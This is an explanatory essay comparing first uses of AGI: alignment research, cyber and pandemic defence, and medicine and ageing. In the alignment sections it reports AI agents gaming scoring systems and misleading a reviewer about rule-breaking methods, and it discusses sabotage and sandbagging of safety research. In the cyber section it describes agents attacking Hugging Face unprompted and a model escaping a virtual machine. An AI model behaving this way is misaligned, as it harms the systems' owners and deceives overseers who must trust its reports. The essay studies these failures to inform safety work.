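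Carlsmith counts experimental alignment research as normal science. He would automate it first and then use it to improve the methods for checking conceptual work. For instance, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could reach those results with the model's help. If they did, the checking method would have worked on a question they couldn't have judged alone. He expects companies to spend a lot on checking methods anyway, because they need them to automate biology and other sciences.

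This is a good answer for experiments, which other people can repeat, but a weaker one for deciding whether a new system is safe enough to use. Carlsmith accepts that this decision is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He also points out that capability researchers who fool themselves can start again after a training run fails, while developers who fool themselves about safety may not get a second attempt.

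### If the systems sabotage it

A system that secretly wanted power would have a reason to do capability research well and safety research badly. Carlsmith calls this differential sabotage. The system could put hidden flaws in its results or hold back its best ideas (sandbagging). Sandbagging may be harder to catch, because the research the system does deliver can be sound. Success in automating biology would then be weak evidence that the system would do safety research well, since it might have no motive to sabotage biology.

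Carlsmith offers three possible replies. The systems that developers want to use may not scheme. If they do, developers may be able to detect or prevent it. If they can't, they could try to get good research out of systems they know they can't trust, but he finds this option "quite scary". This approach would also require people to judge the research very well, so anyone who takes the evaluation problem seriously should not expect much from it.

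There is already some evidence of sabotage. In July 2026 Anthropic published four case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI, and coached whistleblowers. The false labels are the most relevant, because labelling AI behaviour is routine safety work. The objection predicts that models will single out safety research, however, and these cases don't show that. In June Anthropic described a way to test defences against sabotage spread thinly over many tasks, including sandbagging on alignment research.

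### If useful systems are already too dangerous

AI may become too dangerous to use before it is capable enough to help with alignment research. OpenAI conceded in a 2022 plan, quoted by the blogger dmm, that even the least capable models able to help might already be too dangerous without proper alignment. Connor Leahy and his co-authors, whom Carlsmith quotes, complained in 2024 that such plans get the order wrong, because "we first need to achieve alignment to safely and effectively leverage AIs".

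Yudkowsky's version is more specific. He told Ngo that safety research requires skill in AI programming and human psychology. A system could use the same skills to improve itself and to manipulate the people checking it. If he is right, safety research is one of the worst first uses for an AGI, which helps explain why he and Soares would enhance human intelligence first.

Carlsmith allows that there may be no sweet spot, or that progress may be too fast for developers to use it. But enhancing human intelligence would probably take a long time, and so require a long global pause, which he doubts anyone can achieve. He thinks it would be foolish to give up the most powerful tool available before anyone has seriously tried to use it. He also argues that an AI capable of taking control from people would be capable of top-level alignment research, so somebody would probably have an AI that could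 do this research for at least a while before people lost control. This is only partly reassuring, because such an AI might not exist until a disaster is already possible.

If Yudkowsky's claim held for all alignment research, no AI system would do any of it well until it was dangerous. Two studies at Anthropic in 2026 count against that, though he could fairly reply that they tested the easy part of the work.

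### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The first, which Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarised in April, used weak-to-strong supervision, a problem that Leike, Sutskever and others had studied at OpenAI in 2023. If people ever have to supervise an AI more capable than they are, they will give it flawed feedback, and they will want it to learn what they meant and not copy their mistakes. Weak-to-strong supervision imitates this with two models. A weak model labels examples in place of the humans, often wrongly. A strong model then trains on those labels, with the aim of becoming much better than the weak model.

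The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (method − weak baseline) / (ceiling − weak baseline)

Here "method" is the strong model's score after training with the method being tested, the weak baseline is the teacher's score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60 per cent of answers right and the ceiling is 80 per cent. If the strong model scores 75 per cent after training with the method, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A score of 60 per cent would give a PGR of 0, and a lower score would give a negative PGR.

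*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the full account. Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, was a co-author. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The teacher model had half a billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), and the strong model had four billion. To set a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23.

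Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem in parallel. Each had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague suggestion about where to start, and they shared their findings on a forum. They chose their own ideas, ran the experiments and analysed the results. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, they reached a PGR of 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. In the example above, the human result would be a score of 64.6 per cent and the copies' result would be 79.4 per cent.

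Without the suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Strict instructions about how to work made them do worse. Several of their successful methods came from directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

The researchers then tried their two selected methods on other tasks, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The better one scored 0.94 on judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 on judging code, which was still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse.

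Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods at production scale, training Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own systems. The score improved by half a point, which is within the noise. The method estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each example, combines this with the strong model's own prediction, and corrects the labels. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues call it one of the best and report that it scored 0.78 on the original task. The trial therefore seems to provide little evidence about the method that reached 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that they obtained Sonnet's predictions too crudely, but they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were found on.

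The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some abused this by changing one uncertain answer at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On the coding task, some ran the programs they were supposed to judge. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the cheating entries, but unlimited scoring still lets an agent fit its method to the test. The results on new tasks are therefore better evidence than the 0.97, and they are encouraging but uneven.

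Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from coming up with ideas to designing good tests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the real question was when machines would be able to propose their own research directions effectively, since setting directions was the only meaningful part people had played in the study (Import AI newsletter, 2026).

### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

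In the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner put Clark's question to the test by giving teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, up to 48 hours to correct one kind of bad behaviour in a small open model. They studied ten kinds, including deception, flattery, inventing facts, seeking power, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and saw the resulting score. Agents could not simply have the small model imitate a stronger one, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

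The score works like the PGR, with a perfect result as the ceiling. The agents' best methods closed 96 per cent of the gap for reward hacking (gaming a measure of success without doing what the user wants) and 82 per cent for deception, but only 26 per cent for flattery. For each of the ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Most of the gains remained when another AI questioned the model over several turns, and when the researchers applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times larger.

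For comparison, 28 human researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. They had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had published on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea improved safety without damaging the model's other abilities.

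Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which were bound to look good by luck. Researchers at the leading companies might also have done better, with more time and more reason to try. A fairer test would let both sides revise equally often.

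They answered Clark by starting 30 new runs from the human ideas and comparing them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so on these problems the agents didn't much need people to tell them where to start, although people had still chosen the failures and the benchmarks.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This is close to OpenAI's 2023 plan to have one generation of AI align the next. Using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet closed 65 per cent of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet was working directly to improve the score that the researchers used to compare the two versions.

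A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a method that broke the rules. The agent that confirmed the cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed whatever that model tends to miss.

### Work that nobody can score

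In Carlsmith's terms, both studies are "number go up" work. They don't show that AI can do the normal science his optimism rests on, let alone conceptual research. Both teams acknowledged this limit. Wen and colleagues chose a problem with a single objective score, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute explain what could go wrong with this approach. They assume for the sake of argument that no AI system is scheming. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI helps to produce an overall safety assessment of the next, an estimate of how likely the new system is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. If the estimated risk is low enough, developers release the system and it helps to assess its successor.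 If one estimate is wrong, a misaligned system could end up helping to assess the next one.

Nobody can check that estimate directly, because the only real test would be to give the system a chance to do serious harm. Researchers have to rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and judge how much these reveal about behaviour in the world, and they have no benchmark for checking that judgement. An agent that learns from their approval will learn to produce whatever convinces them, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that people are worst at noticing. The agent may also make mistakes that no human would, such as giving a secret test for scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model taking it.

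A thousand safety papers by automated researchers might contain much less independent evidence than they appear to, because copies of one model share their training and probably many of their blind spots. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a new system is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same assumption, and are wrong only when it is, the chance is one in five.

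Human scientists make such mistakes too. As Bowkis and colleagues recall, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to drop the idea. They could be wrong for decades without serious harm, but the developers of a superintelligence might release it before anyone noticed a similar error.

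Anthropic hopes that the measurable work will help with the rest. If agents found a method of weak-to-strong supervision that worked in many fields, developers could use it to train agents on tasks that people can't score well. But they would have to trust the method on those tasks, and the one Anthropic tried in production didn't clearly carry over even to a larger model on a similar task. Bowkis and colleagues find the same problem in other proposals. For example, a model might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, but its predictions would be no better a guide to honesty than the tests are.

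They suggest tests that would provide better evidence than another benchmark. Researchers could give an agent the notes from a finished research project that isn't in its training data and see whether it reaches the right conclusions. They could have non-experts use AI to judge work in a field where experts know the answer. They could also have one team hide errors in a collection of papers and see how many another team finds with AI assistance. Good results would support using an early AGI for much more of the research. However, these tests only work on questions whose answers somebody already knows, and a superintelligence will raise some questions whose answers nobody knows.

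## Should it first defend against cyberattacks and pandemics?

It is easier to check whether a defence works than to predict how a superintelligence will behave. When an AI system finds a security flaw in a program, engineers can reproduce the attack, write a fix and see whether the attack still works. When it proposes a vaccine, a trial can show whether fewer people fall ill. People who favour this first use want to make software, buildings and health systems hard to attack before somebody misuses a powerful AI or loses control of one. They don't have to stop every other AI project to do this.

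### Protection before the threat

Bostrom calls the general idea differential technological development. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he advised slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce the risks from nature or from other inventions. He suspected that if research continues, people will eventually invent every important technology that is possible. If so, nobody can prevent a dangerous invention forever, but people can still affect the order in which inventions arrive. For example, a vaccine will save more people if it is ready a year before an engineered virus appears than if it comes a year after.

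Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, developed this idea into a programme called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wanted faster work on protection against physical attack, disease, hacking and misinformation. Unlike Goertzel, he did not want a central guardian. He argued that where defence is easy, people can be safe without giving power to whoever promises to protect them.

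The programme depends on telling protective technology from dangerous technology. An air filter is no use as a weapon, but a system that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders. Companies also cannot easily build defensive skills alone. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sees skill at cyberattacks as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. AI companies have therefore tried to favour defenders by controlling who can use the models.

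### Who got the models first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it believed could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It did not release the model to the public, but gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). The model had already found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD.

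Eight weeks later the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. On 6 October the company opened three levels of access to newer models for security professionals who could show that they qualified. The first partners therefore had a six-month lead over most of their profession.

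OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August, according to the company's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models with fewer safeguards. Daybreak Red gives them models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security work, including writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent of a set of requests for advanced attack techniques, while the general GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2 per cent even with Blue access.

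OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra further. On 1 September, it rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* (2026), making Astra its first model to reach that level. The rating means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to Astra's full abilities and planned to include Daybreak Blue members at an unstated date. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them.

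A company that runs such a programme decides who counts as a defender. OpenAI sees defensive security sales as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune, so it has a commercial reason to prefer large customers. The choice of partners is still defensible, because a fix by Microsoft or the Linux Foundation protects people who have never heard of either programme. But without a list of names, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the testers were the best choice.

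### Finding a flaw and fixing it

After an AI system reports a flaw, somebody has to confirm that it is real and tell the software's maintainers. The maintainers have to write a fix, and users have to install it. By convention, whoever found the flaw keeps the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix appears if that comes sooner.

Anthropic has scanned open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and publishes counts for them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

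| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The security expert Bruce Schneier complained early on, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. In its update of 22 May, Anthropic had offered three explanations for the low number of patches: most of the 90-day periods had not run out, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people doing the repairs were already overloaded.

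By November the first explanation no longer applied to any flaw in the May column. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by May, about 60 per cent of those reports would have had no known fix after more than five months. The true figure is uncertain, because some fixes were unannounced and because Anthropic later found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them. But overload now looks like the main cause of the delay. Of the 37,966 possible flaws on Anthropic's list in November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376. They confirmed 94 per cent of these as real, so false alarms explain little of the delay.

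Much of the world's software depends on very few people. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites Linux Foundation and Harvard research on widely used open-source projects. In 94 per cent of them, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90 per cent of the code added in a year. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

Organisations that own their code do much better at fixing flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to the customers fixing their own code.

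OpenAI addressed this problem more directly by paying for repairs. With the security firm Trail of Bits, it set up Patch the Planet, in which engineers spend a week on a project, check the AI's findings and write fixes for the maintainers to approve. In the first week they filed 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). By early November, Trail of Bits had counted 2,055 issues in 72 codebases. Its engineers had written fixes for 679 of them, and maintainers had accepted 472, or 23 per cent of the issues found. That is nearly twice Anthropic's share, though these maintainers had agreed to take part. The result suggests that a defensive AGI should spend much of its time writing and testing repairs, with skilled people to check them.

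A software patch protects users only after they install it. The US National Security Agency found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept it secret in order to use it. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's attack tool, and on 12 May other attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers for ransom. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack had disrupted at least 80 of the 236 health service trusts in England. A faster way of finding flaws would not have helped these trusts, because the fix had already been available for 59 days.

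Publishing a patch can put people who don't install it at greater risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. AI makes that comparison faster.

### How long the lead lasts

Defenders might win in the end without any lead. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that as both sides put more effort into finding flaws, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later, once few flaws remain for anyone to find. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a program has N flaws, an attacker finds each one with probability a, and defenders find and close each one with probability d. If the two searches are independent, the attacker can expect to have

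N × a × (1 − d)

usable flaws. Take a program with 100 flaws and give both sides the same ability. If a and d are both 0.1, the attacker has 9 usable flaws. At 0.5 the number rises to 25, and at 0.95 it falls to about 5. An attacker may need only one, but the trend favours defence.

The calculation changes if defenders find flaws but leave most of them unfixed. Suppose both sides find 95 per cent of a program's flaws, but defenders fix only 12 per cent of those they find. The attacker can then use about 84 of every 100 flaws, so better models would have made the program less safe.

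A head start helps if it lasts longer than the time needed to confirm and report a flaw, repair it and install the fix. Mythos Preview's head start over other leading companies' models was very short, as GPT-5.5 matched it in the same month. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time on AISI's expert-level tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. But OpenAI could still restrict or monitor its model.

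Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding which older closed models the best open ones roughly matched in performance. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as the best closed models from February, and about as well on long simulated attacks as one from November 2025. AISI concluded that open models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It cautioned that the result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

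In July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 with plans to publish its weights. One of UK AISI's tests is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with nobody defending it, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the US government's testing centre, found that Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. This came only 100 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts. On a separate test of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the leading models did so on 20 on average. This suggests that open models were catching up faster on simple targets than on hard ones.

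A lead of four to seven months is long enough to protect browsers that update themselves and new code that developers can check before release. It is too short to fix most of the open-source flaws in Anthropic's count. Hospital equipment and industrial machines that owners rarely update may stay exposed for years. Organisations that can already fix flaws quickly therefore benefit most from giving defenders the model first, unless somebody also pays for repairs elsewhere.

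### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. They had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can turn known flaws into working exploits, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

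No human attacker was involved, and the agents had been assigned legitimate security research. In preparing Astra, OpenAI planned for two dangers: malicious people using the model to attack others, and the model taking unauthorised actions when no user intends harm. The second can arise during development as well as after release, so giving access only to trusted defenders does not remove it.

OpenAI later built a test based on the incident, combining the hardest ExploitGym tasks with tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 per cent of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about the failure it was testing for. OpenAI also believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the original attack. That is less reassuring for a defenders-first programme, because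 testers switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do, and approved defenders receive models with fewer of them.

An AGI assigned to cyber defence would need strong containment before it started work. OpenAI recommends that Daybreak members run the agents in a sealed environment, but GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from a virtual machine three times when Trail of Bits asked it to try. A virtual machine is a simulated computer meant to contain whatever runs inside it. On its last escape, the model found three unknown flaws by itself and combined them. The incident led OpenAI to pause some of its training for two weeks to improve its own containment.

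### Pandemics

Defence against pandemics relies less on software and more on equipment and public money. AI could probably help most with detection. Laboratories can read the genetic material in a city's wastewater and look for sequences that are becoming more common. An AI system could pick out an unfamiliar or engineered virus among millions of harmless fragments. If infections double every four days, an alarm raised 12 days earlier comes when there are one-eighth as many infections. But somebody has to collect the samples and pay for the sequencing, even in years without an outbreak.

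Vaccines take longer to test and make than to design. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and its US government partners settled the design of their vaccine two days later. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, and American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Designing it instantly would have saved only two days out of more than eleven months. AI could contribute more against viruses such as HIV, for which scientists have failed for decades to design a vaccine. It could also help plan trials and improve production, but it couldn't remove the wait to see whether vaccinated people stay well. Supply was also slow. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Governments can shorten these delays by paying for spare factories and ordering doses before a trial ends.

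Cleaner air would work against an airborne disease that nobody had yet identified. Buildings can bring in more outdoor air, filter the air they have, or use far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that inactivates airborne germs and appears to be much safer for skin and eyes than ordinary germicidal lamps. Engineers estimate the benefit with the Wells–Riley equation:

P = 1 − e^(−Iqpt/Q)

Here P is a person's chance of infection, I is the number of infectious people in the room, q is the rate at which each gives off infectious doses, p is the rate at which the person breathes in air, t is the time spent there, and Q is the supply of clean air. If the chance of infection is 40 per cent, supplying five times as much clean air reduces it to about 10 per cent.

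AI might design cheaper lamps or model airflow through a building, but most of the work is manufacturing and installation. The equipment is almost useless to an attacker, unlike a model that finds software flaws, so governments have no reason to restrict it to trusted users. Vaccine research, by contrast, is dual use. Governments could start improving the air in schools and hospitals without waiting for an AGI, and the finished buildings would be safer whichever pathogen came next.

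## Should it first be applied to medicine and ageing?

The main attractions of applying the first AGI to medicine are that it would reduce a harm that already happens every day and that few people would object if it succeeded. Ageing and disease will kill most people alive today, whether or not anyone releases an engineered virus.

### A plan in three stages

The fullest proposal, *Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension* (Batin, Turchin and colleagues, 2017), sets out what narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence could each do to keep people alive. It concentrates on ageing because more than three-quarters of deaths in the United States happen at 65 or over. Curing one disease adds little to average life expectancy, because someone who survives cancer at 80 is still likely to die of something else before long.

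In the first stage, narrow AI would look for geroprotectors, drugs intended to slow ageing. Several drugs lengthen the lives of mice by 10 to 15 per cent, and Batin and colleagues guess that each might lengthen human life by about 5 per cent. If five such drugs worked together and their effects multiplied, an 80-year lifespan would increase to about 102 years (80 × 1.05⁵). But some drugs interfere with each other, so researchers would have to test combinations. Even at a single dose, ten drugs allow 1,024 combinations (2¹⁰) and 20 allow more than a million. The hope was that a neural network could pick out the promising ones, much as DeepMind's AlphaGo picked promising moves in Go.

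Researchers would also use narrow AI to look for biomarkers of ageing, which are measurements, such as blood pressure, that help predict how long a person will live. Without biomarkers, researchers have to wait for people in a trial to die before they can tell whether a drug works.

In the second stage, an AGI would work as a physician, following each person's health through wearable sensors, adjusting treatment daily and ordering drugs. It would also work as a scientist, forming hypotheses, running experiments in robotic laboratories and writing up the results with less and less human help. Robots in patients' homes would collect data for drug trials, which should make the trials cheaper. Later, tiny devices in the blood would check for disease, then treat it, and eventually repair the damage caused by ageing.

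In the last stage, which Batin and colleagues present as speculation, a superintelligence would replace the body's cells with machines that repair themselves, or upload people's minds. For anyone who died too early, they suggest cryonics, which means freezing the body in the hope that later technology can revive the person, or keeping enough personal records for an AI to reconstruct the person. Whether a reconstruction would be the same person is a philosophical question that better medicine wouldn't settle.

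They could not count on AGI coming soon. On pessimistic forecasts, people would have only narrow AI until 2075, and they meant the first stage to make good use of those years. They accepted that an early AGI would make the work on geroprotectors obsolete before it produced any benefit. General models have come quickly and can already do some of a scientist's work, but nobody has yet shown in a trial that any drug lengthens human life by slowing ageing.

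### Longevity escape velocity

The first stage is supposed to keep people alive until the later ones. Aubrey de Grey, who studies ageing, uses the term "longevity escape velocity" for the point at which medicine adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. Anyone who reaches that point doesn't need a finished cure for ageing, because treatments keep improving at least as fast as the person declines.

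That would take very rapid progress. An adult's yearly risk of death doubles about every seven years, a pattern called the Gompertz law. A treatment that halved the risk at every age would therefore give people the risk of someone seven years younger, and add only about seven years of life. To cancel the effect of ageing completely, the death rate at each age would have to fall every year by

1 − 2^(−1/7) ≈ 9.4 per cent

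A person's own risk would then stay the same as they aged. In rich countries, death rates at older ages have usually fallen by one or two per cent a year, so medicine would have to improve roughly five to nine times as fast and keep doing so.

Batin and colleagues were hopeful because some measures of AI ability were doubling every year, much faster than the risk of death doubles with age. The comparison is weak because doubling a model's benchmark score doesn't halve anyone's risk of dying. The researchers also acknowledge that hospitals adopt new methods slowly.

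They also made a mistake about how long people would live without ageing. They took the lowest yearly risk of death in American figures, 0.000084 for ten-year-old girls, and wrote that someone who kept that risk for life could expect to live 5,925 years. With a constant yearly risk h, the mean is 1/h and the median is (ln 2)/h:

mean = 1 / 0.000084 ≈ 11,900 years

median = 0.693 / 0.000084 ≈ 8,250 years

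Half the mean is 5,952, so they may have halved the right answer and then swapped two digits. The error barely affects their argument, since all of these numbers are enormous. The choice of baseline matters more. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) starts from healthy people in their early twenties, whose yearly risk of death is about 0.0007, and gets a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Most deaths at that age have external causes, such as accidents, which a cure for ageing would not prevent.

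### Other people who put disease early

Several heads of AI companies also put disease near the top of the list, but they disagree about whether an AGI should do the work, as earlier writers did. Goertzel gave his AI Nanny a mandate to help abolish disease and involuntary death, but only as one of its many duties as a guardian.

Hassabis would have preferred to seek medical cures with specialised AI before releasing AGI. In an interview that Clubic's *Le mea culpa du Prix Nobel de l'IA* dates to early April 2026, he told the journalist Cleo Abram that he would have kept general AI in the laboratory, perhaps for a decade or two longer, while scientists worked on it together as physicists do at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. According to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis wanted to keep AI in the lab longer*, he imagined releasing many specialised systems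 like AlphaFold in the meantime, so that people could have had cures for cancer without waiting for AGI. The success of ChatGPT ended that plan by starting a commercial race. In February 2026, Ta Nea's *Demis Hassabis για Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reported that he expected AI to transform medicine within 10 to 15 years.

Amodei gives the general system a much larger role. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagined an AI that works as a biologist, designing and directing experiments as well as analysing the data. He thought it could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, enough to eliminate most cancer and perhaps double the human lifespan. Constantin reported in *Can AI cure cancer?* (2026) that by November 2026 Amodei was telling investors in Anthropic's stock market flotation that AI could cure cancer within a decade.

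Mustafa Suleyman, who announced a superintelligence team at Microsoft in November 2025, proposes a "medical superintelligence" that would be far better than doctors at diagnosis and planning treatment. Its developers would limit its scope and autonomy.

All three executives have something to gain from such promises. In August, *AI giants lean into health care to stall public backlash* (Bettelheim, 2026) described health care as a way for AI companies to improve their image. A real cure might well make people more willing to accept AI, but a promise with a date could make them less willing if the date passes and people are still dying of cancer.

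### What a year of delay costs

If an AGI could prevent most deaths from ageing, every day without it means deaths that could have been prevented. Batin and colleagues put these at 100,000 a day and cite Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), but that paper doesn't contain the figure. It matches an estimate by de Grey, who attributed about two-thirds of the world's roughly 150,000 daily deaths to ageing. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day.

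If the AGI could prevent 100,000 deaths a day, a year's delay would mean 36.5 million more deaths, or about 0.45 per cent of the 8.2 billion people alive. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay therefore breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.45 percentage points. If the AGI could prevent all 170,000 daily deaths, the break-even reduction would be about 0.76 points.

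The same calculation applies to smaller decisions. Suppose a developer prioritises safety research when using its AGI, and cures arrive three months later as a result. The delay would lead to about nine million deaths, but it would be worth it if the research lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.11 percentage points. Nobody can measure the risk that precisely, but someone who puts it at 10 per cent would only have to believe that the research removes about a ninetieth of it.

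The count overstates the benefit of choosing medicine, because it is based on the assumption that cures would save everybody from the day the AGI begins work. It also counts the death of a 90-year-old as the same loss as the death of a child, which is true only if treatment would have given both centuries of healthy life.

### Bostrom on timing

Bostrom does assume centuries of healthy life in his 2026 paper. He asks when the world should launch a superintelligence if the only people who count are those now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Someone with 40 years left can expect to gain from an immediate launch if

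(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the risk that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

He then lets people wait while safety research reduces the danger. Let p₀ be the risk if they launch today, r the rate at which it falls, m₀ the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The best length of time to wait is

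t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the answer is zero or negative, they should launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

A long wait makes sense only when the danger is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety hardly improves, more people die during the wait while the danger barely falls, and if it improves very fast, a short wait is enough.

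Bostrom adds that people who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer, while the prospect of a much better life after the launch favours launching sooner. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He also expects safety research to speed up once researchers have a finished AGI to study. If it does, the best policy, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it fully.

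But the model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. Its death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5 per cent of people die in each year of delay. The real rate, calculated from his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, is about 0.76 per cent, because most people are young enough to survive the next few years. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, waiting is worthwhile at his rate only if safety work lowers the risk by more than about 9 per cent a year, while at the real rate a little under 3 per cent is enough.

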